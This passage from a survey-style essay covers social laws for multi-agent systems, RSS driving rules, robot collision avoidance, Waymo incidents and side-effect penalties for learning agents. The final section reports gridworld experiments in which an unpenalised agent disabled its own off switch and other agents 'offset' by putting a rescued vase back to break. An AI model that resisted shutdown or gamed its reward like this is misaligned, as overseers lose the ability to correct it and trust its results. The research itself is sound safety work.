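Looser laws also tend to require better sensors. A rule that lets drivers overtake on a country road when nothing is coming the other way works only if they can see oncoming traffic. At night with poor headlights, a complete ban on overtaking is safer. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz therefore also study simple laws, which require agents to distinguish between fewer situations.

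A designer who has to change the rules of an existing system may care more about disruption. In *Conservative Social Laws*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge argue that people are more likely to accept a law that changes the status quo as little as possible. The easiest way to measure the change is to count the transitions between states that the law forbids, but this can include changes that make no difference. For example, if an administrator may lend a laptop to any of three teachers, and all that matters is whether some teacher has it, banning loans to one of them still counts as a change. The paper therefore also considers measures that first merge states with the same relevant properties.

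### Laws that agents have a reason to keep

Shoham and Tennenholtz assumed that every programmer would obey the law, which is reasonable inside one department but less so among competitors. In *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, Tennenholtz (1998) asks which laws two self-interested agents would keep without being forced to. He assumes that each agent judges an action by the worst result it could have. A law is stable if it guarantees both agents an acceptable payoff and neither can guarantee itself more by breaking the law while the other obeys. All of an agent's permitted actions must also guarantee it the same payoff, since otherwise it would ignore some of them.

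Laws that leave agents a choice can be stable when exact instructions are not. Suppose two agents each invest in one of four options, P, Q, R and S. The game is symmetric, and the table gives one agent's payoff. If the other agent chooses R or S, this agent gets 0 whatever it chooses.

| This agent chooses | Other agent chooses P | Other agent chooses Q |
|---|---|---|
| P or Q | 1 | 1 |
| R | 0 | 3 |
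| S | 3 | 0 |

If the law requires the other agent to choose P, this agent can guarantee itself 3 by breaking the law and choosing S. If the law requires the other agent to choose Q, this agent can guarantee itself 3 by choosing R. But if the law forbids only R and S, the other agent might choose either P or Q. Choosing R or S could then yield 0, while obeying the law guarantees 1. The numbers are illustrative, but the structure follows Tennenholtz's proof.

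This stability depends on the agents being cautious. An agent that cares about its average payoff, and thinks the other is equally likely to choose P or Q, expects 1.5 from breaking the law and 1 from keeping it. Even for cautious agents, some games have no stable law. Finding a stable law when one exists is NP-complete, but becomes tractable if one agent has far fewer strategies than the other.

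### When some agents break the law

A law may also have to work even when some agents break it for no good reason. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, in *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*, list several causes of disobedience. An agent might never receive the message announcing a rule, it might think the rule is against its interests, or it might be a computer virus. Incentives don't stop a virus, and penalties are difficult to impose on the internet, where violations are hard to detect and may come from another country.

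Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2008), in *Robust Normative Systems*, therefore ask whose obedience a law depends on. In their example, four agents take turns to claim or release one printer, two scanners and three PCs:

| Agent | Needs at the same time |
|---|---|
| 1 | Printer and PC |
| 2 | Printer and scanner |
| 3 | Scanner and PC |
| 4 | Scanner |

Under the law, an agent that holds everything it needs must release it all on its next turn. The objective is for every agent to get everything it needs again and again. The law achieves this if agents 1 and 2 obey and at least one of agents 3 and 4 does too. Agents 1 and 2 must both obey because either could otherwise keep the only printer for ever. If neither agent 3 nor agent 4 obeyed, they could take a scanner each and never return them, which would leave agent 2 without one.

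A designer who knows this can focus on making agents 1 and 2 reliable. Ågotnes and colleagues also define a cruder measure, k-robustness, which is the number of agents that could disobey, whichever they are, without defeating the law. The printer law does badly on this measure because disobedience by either agent 1 or agent 2 alone is enough to defeat it.

Checking whether a given group's obedience is sufficient is co-NP-complete in general, roughly as hard as finding a useful law. The check is easy when the objective must hold in every possible course of events, because obedience by more agents only removes possibilities and so cannot make such an objective fail.

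Disobedience can also be a sign that a rule is bad. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, propose a system that distinguishes between kinds of rule-breaking. It penalises some violations but also records them as possible reasons for reform, while it penalises trolls without giving them any influence over the rules.

### Logical objectives and automatic checks

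Shoham and Tennenholtz's definition covers objectives about whether an agent can get from one state to another, but the printer law's objective is about what happens again and again. In 2007, Wiebe van der Hoek, Mark Roberts and Michael Wooldridge generalised social laws by letting the designer write the objective as a logical formula. In the version that Ågotnes and colleagues use, the system is a map of states with an arrow for each possible step. A law deletes some of the arrows but must leave at least one leading out of each state. The law is effective if the formula is true of the remaining map. A computer can check this quickly for a given law, but finding an effective law is again NP-complete.

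Erez Karpas, Alexander Shleyfman and Tennenholtz brought the idea to automated planning in 2017. Planning programs use a standard language that describes each action by the conditions it requires and the changes it makes. The 2017 method translates the question of whether a law is robust into an ordinary planning problem that existing programs can solve (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026, *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments*). It also lets designers specify which conditions an agent should wait for, so that an agent that finds the disk full, for example, waits for space instead of failing. But waiting can cause deadlock, as when A waits for B's output and B waits for A to free space. Later work extended these checks to numerical quantities, continuous time and agents that replan after a failure. Ronen Nir, Shleyfman and Karpas also automated the search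 for laws by trying different sets of forbidden actions.

### Laws under chance and reward

All these models cover only whether an agent reaches its goal or an objective holds, and they leave out probabilities. No law can guarantee that a robot whose wheels sometimes slip will reach its goal, and how soon a program finishes its job may matter. Fernandez and colleagues extend social laws to stochastic games, in which all agents act at once and their joint choice determines each agent's reward and the probability of each possible next state.

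Every agent has a default policy, which is usually to do nothing. The single-agent projection for agent i is the decision problem that agent i would face if all the others followed their defaults. Agent i can solve this problem as if it were alone. With five agents and four actions each, it compares four actions in each state instead of 1,024 combinations. The baseline, Eᵢ, is the total reward that agent i can expect from its best policy in the projection. The paper calls this the "guaranteed utility", although it isn't guaranteed if the other agents depart from their defaults.

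The system is α-robust, for 0 < α ≤ 1, if each agent i receives at least αEᵢ when every agent follows a policy that is optimal in its own projection. If α is 0.9, an agent that plans as if it were alone loses at most a tenth of what it expected.

An agent may have several equally good policies, and some combinations of them may work badly together. Fernandez and colleagues find the worst combination in two steps:

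1. Solve each agent's projection, and list the actions that are optimal for it in each state.
2. For each agent i, construct a worst-case decision process. A single imaginary controller chooses for all the agents, may use only the actions on their lists, and tries to make agent i's reward as low as possible. Call the resulting reward Fᵢ.

Their theorem states that the highest level of robustness the system achieves is

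α* = minᵢ Fᵢ / Eᵢ.

This holds because the controller's worst choice is a combination of individually optimal policies. The agents could end up with that combination, so α cannot be higher than the lowest ratio. The controller could have chosen any such combination, so none of them can give agent i less than Fᵢ.

The disk example shows how a law changes these quantities. B earns 10 for a finished job and loses 1 for each hour of delay, and A expects 8 if B leaves A's files alone but 3 if B deletes them. Suppose A's default is to finish its job and clear its space in three hours, and B's default is to do nothing.

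| Law | E for A | F for A | E for B | F for B | α* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0.375 |
| Nobody may delete another agent's files | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 1 |

Without a law, B's best plan is to delete at once. The law makes B wait, which lowers its reward by 3 and spares A a loss of 5. Two designers may have chosen their reward scales separately, which is a problem for social orderings. Dividing F by E also avoids this problem. If A's designer multiplied all of A's rewards by ten, the ratio for A would stay the same, but it would change if she added a constant to every reward.

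A high α is not enough to make a law good. Fernandez and colleagues give the example of a 10-mile-per-hour speed limit for autonomous vehicles, which would make the roads very predictable but slow down every journey. An agent can count on α times E, so a strict law with α = 1 and E = 6 guarantees less than a looser one with α = 0.8 and E = 10.

### Swapping corners

The simplest example in the paper is a two-by-two grid. A blue robot wants to go from the northwest corner to the southeast, and a red robot wants to go from the southeast to the northwest. Each robot gets 1 for reaching its goal, and both get 0 if they collide.

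The default policies already cause a difficulty here. If the red robot does nothing, it stands on the blue robot's goal, so the blue robot's projection contains no way to succeed and E is 0. In their experiments, Fernandez and colleagues avoid this by starting each robot outside the grid and letting it enter at its own corner, so that the grid is clear in the other robot's projection. Suppose we do the same here, and count a prompt arrival as 1. Each robot then has E = 1 and two equally short routes:

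| Blue robot goes through | Red robot goes through | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Northeast | Northeast | Collision |
| Northeast | Southwest | Both arrive |
| Southwest | Northeast | Both arrive |
| Southwest | Southwest | Collision |

The worst combination gives F = 0, so the system is not robust at any positive level. A law requiring both robots to move clockwise sends blue through the northeast and red through the southwest. E is still 1 because the permitted route is just as short, and both F and α* rise to 1. An anticlockwise law works equally well.

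The experiments use grids of two rows and n columns, with a cost of 1 for each step and 100 for a collision. The theorem assumes positive rewards; the paper says a similar measure is possible for costs but doesn't give the details. When moves never fail, two robots that each drive along their own row have α = 1 without any law, whether they travel in the same or opposite directions. Robots that swap corners do badly, because each could change rows in any of the n columns without lengthening its trip. A law that makes them move clockwise and change rows at the last possible point brings α back to 1. When moves sometimes fail, no law achieves perfect robustness in this version of the grid.

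In another version, robots can choose their speed. A fast move has a cost of 1 but may slip into the wrong cell, while a slow move has a cost of 2 and never slips. Fernandez and colleagues tested a law that requires every robot to move slowly, with fast moves succeeding 60%, 80% or 100% of the time. At 100%, the law was useless because there were no slips to prevent. At 60% and 80%, it reduced the cost for robots driving in opposite directions in separate rows. For robots swapping corners under the clockwise law, the slow-move law helped on short grids but did more harm than good on long ones. Without the clockwise law, the slow-move law only increased the cost, because the robots could still choose routes that collided.

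On a trip of 20 steps, moving slowly adds about 20 to the cost, ignoring the time that slips would waste. The law is therefore worth having only if it reduces the chance of a collision by at least about 20 percentage points. Fernandez and colleagues suggest that a more complex law, such as slowing down only when another robot is near, might do better.

### Testing the assumptions

The corner-swapping results show that safety can depend heavily on the agents' goals. Two robots that drive in opposite directions, each in its own row, are safe without a law, but the same robots may collide if their goals are in the opposite corners. A robustness check is therefore valid only for the goals it assumes, and Fernandez and colleagues' method requires at least approximate knowledge of every agent's rewards and best policies. Shoham and Tennenholtz's traffic laws require much less information, because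 they keep every point on the grid reachable whatever destinations the robots receive. This is a considerable advantage for programs that work for different users and take on new jobs every hour.

The designer also has to know what the agents can do. Shoham and Tennenholtz point out that a law against leaving rubbish in public places assumes that people can recognise both rubbish and public places. A ban on deleting other agents' files assumes that B can tell whose files they are. The proofs require a complete model of the states and the effects of actions, which a designer can write down for a grid but not for an office network. A rule in ordinary language doesn't include such a model. Even with a model, the number of states grows very quickly as agents are added, and Fernandez and colleagues' method reduces the number of actions to compare but not the number of states.

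The assumption that every agent complies is probably the weakest. Under the first traffic law, robots cannot see each other, so if one breaks down, the robot behind will drive into it. α-robustness doesn't cover such failures either, because in calculating F, the imaginary controller may choose only among policies that are best for each agent on its own. A careless, faulty or hostile agent could therefore push another's reward below F. Rules for self-driving cars have to allow for other drivers' mistakes. Ågotnes and colleagues' analysis of who must obey is the most useful of these refinements for such cases, although it treats obedience as all or nothing and doesn't give its likelihood.

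Finally, the agents have to trust whoever makes the law. Shoham and Tennenholtz build in some fairness by applying the same constraints to everyone and requiring that every agent can reach all the focal states. Later versions dropped this protection to become more general. Ågotnes and colleagues illustrate a technical point with the objective that agent 2 in the printer example might never get what it needs. They decline to discuss why a designer would want that, but a law that achieves it still counts as effective. Fernandez and colleagues leave the choice between competing laws to the designer, who has to weigh one agent's guarantee against another's. If she does this by ranking outcomes for the whole group, Mariotti and Veneziani's theorem applies again.

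## Safe-distance and right-of-way rules for cars and robots

The robots governed by Shoham and Tennenholtz's traffic laws can stop between one grid point and the next. A car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) needs tens of metres to stop, and it shares the road with human drivers who may ignore any law its designer writes. Engineers have nevertheless expressed non-interference as formulas that a car can recalculate many times a second.

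The best-known set of these rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, introduced it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They wanted a proof of safety because road tests would take too long. People drive for about a million hours per fatal accident, and society will probably expect machines to be a thousand times safer. To demonstrate that level of safety through road tests, a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles, and start again after every software change.

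No car can guarantee that it will never be in a crash, since a car with traffic on all sides has no escape if a neighbour swerves into it. RSS therefore aims to ensure that a car never causes a crash. Its baseline comes from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reduce this duty to five rules:

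- Don't run into the car in front.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Treat right of way as something other drivers give you, not something you take.
- Be careful where you can't see far.
- Avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another.

The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) paper considers and rejects a stricter rule, under which a careful driver must not affect other road users at all. A car following that rule could change lanes only when the gap was so large that nobody behind it had to slow down, and it would block traffic. RSS protects people from collisions but not from disruption to their plans, so a car may delay another driver as long as it leaves that driver enough room to brake.

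### The following distance

The main formula gives the smallest safe gap between two cars in one lane. Let v_r and v_f be the speeds of the rear and front cars. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at b_f, just as the rear car is speeding up:

1. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond. If it accelerates at a during that time, it covers v_r ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ.
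2. It then brakes at b_r, the weakest braking the rules allow, and covers another (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_r before it stops.
3. The front car stops after v_f² / 2b_f.

The gap must cover the difference:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_r − v_f² / 2b_f,

or zero if this is negative. It is enough to compare the stopping points because the front car brakes harder than the rear one. Once the front car is slower, it stays slower, so the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped.

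Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, ρ is 1 s, a is 2 m/s², b_r is 4 m/s² and b_f is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 21 m before it brakes and 22²/8 = 60.5 m afterwards, while the front car covers 400/16 = 25 m. The safe gap is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m. The table shows how the safe gap changes when we change one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| As above | 56.5 m |
| The rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 36.3 m |
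| The rear car responds in 0.5 s | 40.4 m |
| The front car never brakes harder than 6 m/s² | 48.2 m |
| The front car could stop instantly | 81.5 m |

Other drivers also depend on how hard the rear car will brake. Someone who pulls in 40 m ahead of the rear car at the same speed is safe if that car will brake at 6 m/s², but not if it will brake at only 4 m/s².

### From a safe gap to a claim about all traffic

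When the gap falls below d_min, the rear car may accelerate by at most a during the response time, and must then brake by at least b_r until the gap is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than b_f. We can prove by induction that the cars never touch. The rear car starts from a safe gap. Each time the gap becomes unsafe, this response either restores a safe gap or stops the rear car without a collision, and the rear car may not set off again until the gap is safe.

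Under RSS, each neighbouring car only sets an upper limit on how fast a car may accelerate, so the lowest limit satisfies them all. RSS therefore avoids the problem that led Hooker and Kim to their principle of joint autonomy, where a plan is compatible with each other agent separately but not with all of them together. The problem would arise if the rules also required drivers to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, because the car in front might be braking at the same time.

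Two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. If they were already side by side, they must stop drifting towards each other; if one was already behind the other, the rear car must brake. At a junction, traffic on the priority route may drive normally as long as the other cars can stop before they enter. But a driver with a green light must brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is room. If another driver fails to respond properly, a car must brake or swerve to avoid the crash, provided this doesn't break its duties to anyone else.

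Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions can occur if all road users follow the rules. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) adds a computer-checked proof for the lengthwise part of their model and translates that model into Python code for testing in simulation.

In mixed traffic, it is not always clear under the rules who is to blame for a crash. Suppose a car follows another at a safe distance, and the leader swerves at the last moment around a stationary car, which the follower then hits. The follower was entitled to assume that the leader was keeping a safe distance from anything ahead. The leader broke the rules but wasn't in the crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that it is unclear whether anyone is responsible.

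### What to expect of other drivers

The proofs hold only if other drivers stay within the assumed limits. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car needs a gap of 61.5 m but has only 56.5 m. Assuming much harder braking would require larger gaps, and at the extreme the car would treat every moving car ahead as if it were standing still. A car at 30 m/s that brakes at 10 m/s² needs 45 m to stop, which is more than many motorway drivers leave. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the limits.

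The engineering body IEEE has standardised part of this. *Overview of P2846* (2022), its slides introducing the project, discusses whether a driver passing a pedestrian should expect the pedestrian to jump into the road at any moment, or only what experience makes reasonably foreseeable. The standard, IEEE 2846-2022, lists a minimum set of assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in certain scenarios. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, covers ways to choose and validate values for those assumptions, and IEEE's working group has also completed an amendment to the standard, 2846a-2025. The standard does not guarantee that a vehicle is safe. It excludes errors in perception and prediction, so a car designed using every assumption on the list could still hit someone its cameras failed to detect.

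*SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting how vehicles will move, instead infers acceleration and braking limits from the past movements of nearby traffic, partly to avoid excessive caution. These limits are more realistic for ordinary driving, but drivers rarely brake as hard as they can, so a short recording may be a poor guide to the emergencies the formula is meant to cover.

The response time may also change. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to cars that rely on remote computers for some of their driving. If the connection added half a second to the response time in the example, the safe gap would grow from 56.5 m to 73.4 m.

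### Robots that each make half the change

Robots in an open warehouse have no lanes or priority routes. In *Reciprocal n-Body Collision Avoidance* (2011), Jur van den Berg, Stephen Guy, Ming Lin and Dinesh Manocha give both robots in a pair the same duty. Each robot needs to know the other's size, position and velocity:

1. It works out which relative velocities would make the two collide within a set time.
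2. If their current relative velocity is one of these, it finds the smallest change, u, that would prevent the collision.
3. It changes its own velocity by at least ½u and relies on the other robot to do the same in the opposite direction.

Each further neighbour adds another limit, and the robot chooses the permitted velocity closest to the one it wants.

Suppose two round robots, each 1 m wide, approach head-on at 1 m/s, with their centres 10 m apart. Their relative velocity is 2 m/s, and it has to change by 0.2 m/s for them to pass without touching. Each robot therefore moves aside at about 0.1 m/s, and after five seconds they pass with their centres 1 m apart. If one keeps going straight and the other makes only its half of the change, their centres would pass 0.5 m apart, so the robots collide.

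A real robot would recalculate its course several times a second, each time making half of the change still needed to avoid a collision. If the other robot refused to give way, the first robot's sideways speed would rise by 0.1 m/s, then 0.05, then 0.025, so it would soon be doing nearly all the avoiding. This works only if the first robot has enough time and room. It also rewards the robot that refuses to give way, which gives a self-interested designer a reason to break the rule.

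Equal shares can be unsafe even when both robots cooperate. *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (2026) points out that a less agile robot may be unable to make half of the change. Its method gives a larger share to the robot that can avoid the collision while departing less from its intended path, then adjusts the shares so that each robot can carry out its own.

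Other methods make one robot in each pair responsible for avoiding the other. *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (2025) has the robots assign this responsibility by auction. *Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation* (2026) uses a central planner to assign it, and proves that no robots collide if each robot estimates its neighbours' movements conservatively. Both methods reduce the number of constraints each robot has to check, but if the responsible robot breaks down, no other robot is responsible for that pair.

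### Learning who gives way

People don't split the work of avoiding each other equally, and several researchers have tried to learn each person's share from data. *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (Cosner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaces worst-case assumptions about other drivers with a learned score, where zero means that the two agents share responsibility equally.

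Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024), in *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions*, instead define responsibility as an agent's willingness to depart from what it wants to do. They start from a control barrier function, a measure of safety h that is positive when the agents are far enough apart. The agents may let h fall only slowly, and more slowly as it nears zero. Each agent i has a desired action uᵢ* and a weight γᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. Leaving out two small correction terms, the model predicts that two agents will choose the actions that minimise

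γ₁(u₁ − u₁*)² + γ₂(u₂ − u₂*)²

among those that respect the limit on h. An agent with a low weight gives way more.

In one of their examples, two agents move along a line, h is the square of the distance between them minus 1, and h may fall no faster than its current value per second. When the agents are 2 m apart, h is 3, so they may approach each other at no more than 0.75 m/s. If each would otherwise move towards the other at 1 m/s, they have to slow down by a total of 1.25 m/s. With equal weights, each slows by 0.625 m/s. If agent 1 has a weight of 0.2, it slows by 1 m/s and stops, while agent 2 slows by only 0.25 m/s.

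To learn the weights, Remy and colleagues run this calculation in reverse, adjusting γ until the predicted actions match what people did. They used recordings of pairs of people who had to swap lanes quickly in a driving simulator. When one car started behind but was going faster, the learned weights had the slower car give way. When both cars started side by side at the same speed, which driver went first varied, and the learned weights were equal.

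Remy, Chang and Leung (2026), in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, dealt with this by predicting a range of possible weights. They tested the method on five minutes of drone recordings from one intersection. Nobody can observe the true weights, so they checked how well the model predicted the cars' positions over the next second.

| Method | Average error | Predictions more than 1 m off at some point |
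|---|---|---|
| Assume that all drivers do what they want | 0.41 m | 49% |
| Five versions of the responsibility model | 0.18–0.22 m | 9–10% |
| Predict actions directly, without responsibility | 0.14 m | 1.3% |

Responsibility clearly explains some of how people drive, but a model without it predicts their driving better. Most cars in the recordings moved at a constant speed, and two of the five versions learned to give everyone the same weight in every situation.

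Both studies also have to guess what each driver wanted to do, and this guess is their baseline. At the intersection, for instance, they assume every driver wants to reach 10 m/s, so a driver who slows down to look for a street sign would appear to be giving way.

The learned weights describe what drivers do, which may differ from what they should do. In RSS, the responsible driver is the one who broke the rules, whereas in these models it is the one who gives way. Someone who forces their way into a lane is therefore responsible under RSS but not under these models. A car that learned from such drivers that the faster car goes first could take the right of way instead of waiting for others to give it.

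Two other methods compare an agent's driving with better driving. *CARGO* (2026) measures an agent's responsibility by how much its action raises the risk of a very bad outcome, compared with a safer policy that stays close to the agent's current behaviour. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) replays a dangerous encounter with a reference driver in place of the car under test. If the reference driver would have avoided the crash, the tested car is at fault. The result may depend on the reference driver, so the paper reports results for three, one of which follows RSS.

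### Hidden pedestrians

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) requires a car to allow for people and vehicles it can't see, but not for unreasonable behaviour by them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let a car assume that a child hidden behind a parked vehicle will not dash into the road. A car could hardly drive down a street with parked vehicles without some such assumption, but children do sometimes run out.

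On January 23, 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026) into whether the car had been careful enough near a school at drop-off time. According to The Washington Times (2026), Waymo said that the car had slowed from 17 to 6 mph before the impact, and that its model predicted an impact at 14 mph if a person had been driving. Waymo's comparison concerns how well the car reacted, while NHTSA is also asking how the car should have been driving before the child appeared.

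Approaching more slowly greatly shortens a car's stopping distance. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) trains driving software on examples in which the car slows to 4 m/s, about 9 mph, before it passes anything that may hide a pedestrian. With the half-second reaction time and maximum braking of 8 m/s² in those examples, a car can stop in 3 m from 9 mph but would need about 7.4 m from 17 mph. However, slowing to 9 mph beside every parked van would hold up a lot of traffic.

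*Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that limits a car's speed according to where any vehicles hidden in a blind spot could go. It also keeps a fallback route ready. In simulations and real-world experiments at intersections with blocked views, the system improved both safety and travel time.

### Harm without a collision

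A stationary car rarely hits anyone, but it can still block other drivers. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at traffic lights that had gone dark. Newsday (2025) reported that some stopped in the middle of intersections and other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before they proceed. The company told Bloomberg Government that its cars had handled 7,000 dark signals successfully, and promised a software update. Axios raised the possibility of hundreds of robotaxis freezing during an earthquake or fire. As far as Waymo's account goes, the cars were stuck because of their confirmation checks, not a distance formula. Under RSS, though, the delay would not have counted as harm.

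A car can also violate someone's right of way without hitting them. Waymo's robotaxis drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin with the buses' red lights flashing and stop arms out. US drivers have to stop for these signals because children may be about to cross. Waymo reported no collisions and issued a software fix, which it said was on all its cars by November 17, 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix had worked (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after November 17, 2025.

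## Simulations of learning agents that avoid harming others' prospects

Traffic rules cover only the harms that engineers foresaw. For example, a car that keeps a safe distance from everything ahead can still drive past a stopped school bus. Some researchers have looked for a general instruction that would discourage a machine from causing harms nobody thought to list. They have tested most of their proposals in gridworlds, which are simulated boards where a program moves one square at a time.

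### Safe and tidy plans

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, gave an early version for planning programs. In one of their examples, a user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90%, and the agent deletes irreplaceable documents without backing them up. They proposed two kinds of constraint, where C is a condition that the user cares about:

- dont-disturb(C): if C was true at the start, no action in the plan may make it false.
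- restore(C): if C was true at the start, it must be true again at the end, unless the goal itself requires it to be false.

For the documents, C could be "the file is on tape or still on the disk". Deleting a file that has not been copied to tape would make C false, so the planner can copy the file to tape first, or drop the deletion and look for another plan. If no plan works, the agent refuses the order, because dont-disturb constraints outrank orders. Restore constraints do not, so the agent will leave a file uncompressed if it has no other way to do its job.

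The baseline for both constraints is the state of the world when the agent receives the order, so the agent doesn't have to repair what was already wrong. If a file it should keep private is already open to everyone, the agent doesn't have to close it. This baseline caused no trouble in 1994 because Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent was the only cause of change in its world, but on a shared disk, A changes things too.

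### Penalties for lost options

Users of Weld and Etzioni's planner have to write down every condition themselves. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues described the same difficulty for agents that learn from reward. A reward that covers one aspect of the environment implicitly gives no weight to everything else. If a robot earns reward only for crossing a room quickly, it will break a vase that stands on the shortest path. The broken vase is a side effect, a change that the robot's objective neither rewards nor penalizes.

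A ban on all irreversible changes would be too strict, since nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead subtract a penalty from the reward at each step:

r − β · d(s; s′).

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state after the agent's action, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how much worse s is than s′, and β sets the size of the penalty. Their measure, relative reachability, is

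d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where N is the number of possible states and x runs through all of them. In the simplest version, R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it can't. A discounted version gives less credit for states that take longer to reach.

Suppose A has two files on the disk, and B can delete them but not recreate them. The disk has four possible states: both files, only the first, only the second, or neither. While both files exist, B can bring about all four. If B deletes one file, it can bring about only two, so d = (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5. If B deletes both, only one state is left and d = 0.75. A cruder measure based only on whether B could return to the baseline would give 1 in both cases, so after deleting one file, B would have no reason to keep the other.

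As before, waiting for space lowers B's reward by 3. Suppose the penalty applies once. If β is 10, deleting one file lowers B's reward by 5, so B waits. If β is 4, deleting the file lowers it by only 2, so B deletes the file.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) uses goals instead of reachable states to measure side effects. Its method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent extra reward functions that it doesn't pursue. The agent learns how well it could pursue each one, and the method penalizes actions that change these abilities compared with doing nothing. Turner and colleagues generated the extra rewards at random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects. They attribute this to dependencies between goals, since damaging a factory machine interferes with every goal that uses it.

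The penalty applied to gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that avoids being switched off keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost. The penalty's weight mattered a great deal. With the scaling used in these simulations, an agent with a weight above 1 never finished its task, because finishing ended the episode and removed every other option. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method by adjusting this weight while the agent runs, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

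A third method, from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), rewards the agent for remaining able to do some unknown task after the current one. For example, an agent that breaks a vase can't later put flowers in it.

All three methods measure what the acting agent could do, which may differ from what other agents could do. If B deletes A's files but keeps a private copy, the simplest version of relative reachability gives B a penalty of zero because B can restore the files, even though A has lost them. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also points out that these methods protect the acting agent's own options. It first constrains harm to the recipient of the agent's care, and lets the agent pursue its own objective only within that constraint.

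### Three baselines

The penalty depends as much on the baseline as on the measure. Researchers have mainly compared three:

| Baseline | What the agent compares the present state with | Bad behaviour it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Preventing changes that others make |
| Inaction | The world as it would be now if the agent had never acted | Undoing its own good work |
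| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Ignoring harm that it has already set in motion |

Krakovna and colleagues simulated a small sushi restaurant to test the starting state as a baseline for penalising side effects. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and can get there equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. An agent without any penalty usually left the dish alone. With a starting-state baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish away, because eating it is irreversible and would have made many states unreachable. With either inaction baseline, the agents left the dish alone, because the person would have eaten it anyway.

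A second conveyor belt simulation exposed a fault in the inaction baseline. The belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an agent that rescues it keeps receiving a penalty for the difference. In the experiments, agents with discounted relative reachability collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

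Under stepwise inaction, the agent is penalized only once for each action, so it gains nothing by putting the vase back. Turner and colleagues compared versions of their method in five gridworlds. An ordinary learning agent pushed a crate into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its own off switch. The full method with stepwise inaction avoided all three and did not interfere with other processes. When the researchers changed only the baseline, the version that used the starting state blocked a moving pallet, and the version that used inaction put the vase back.

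Stepwise inaction has trouble with delayed effects. Once an agent has dropped a vase from a tall building, the vase will break even if the agent does nothing more, so the agent isn't penalized when it lands. The usual remedy is to simulate the future with and without the latest action and compare the results. But Krakovna and colleagues showed in 2020 that this can still fail. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent is penalized for the vase as soon as it opens the door. After that, leaving the door open counts as doing nothing, so closing it doesn't reduce the penalty and the agent leaves it open.

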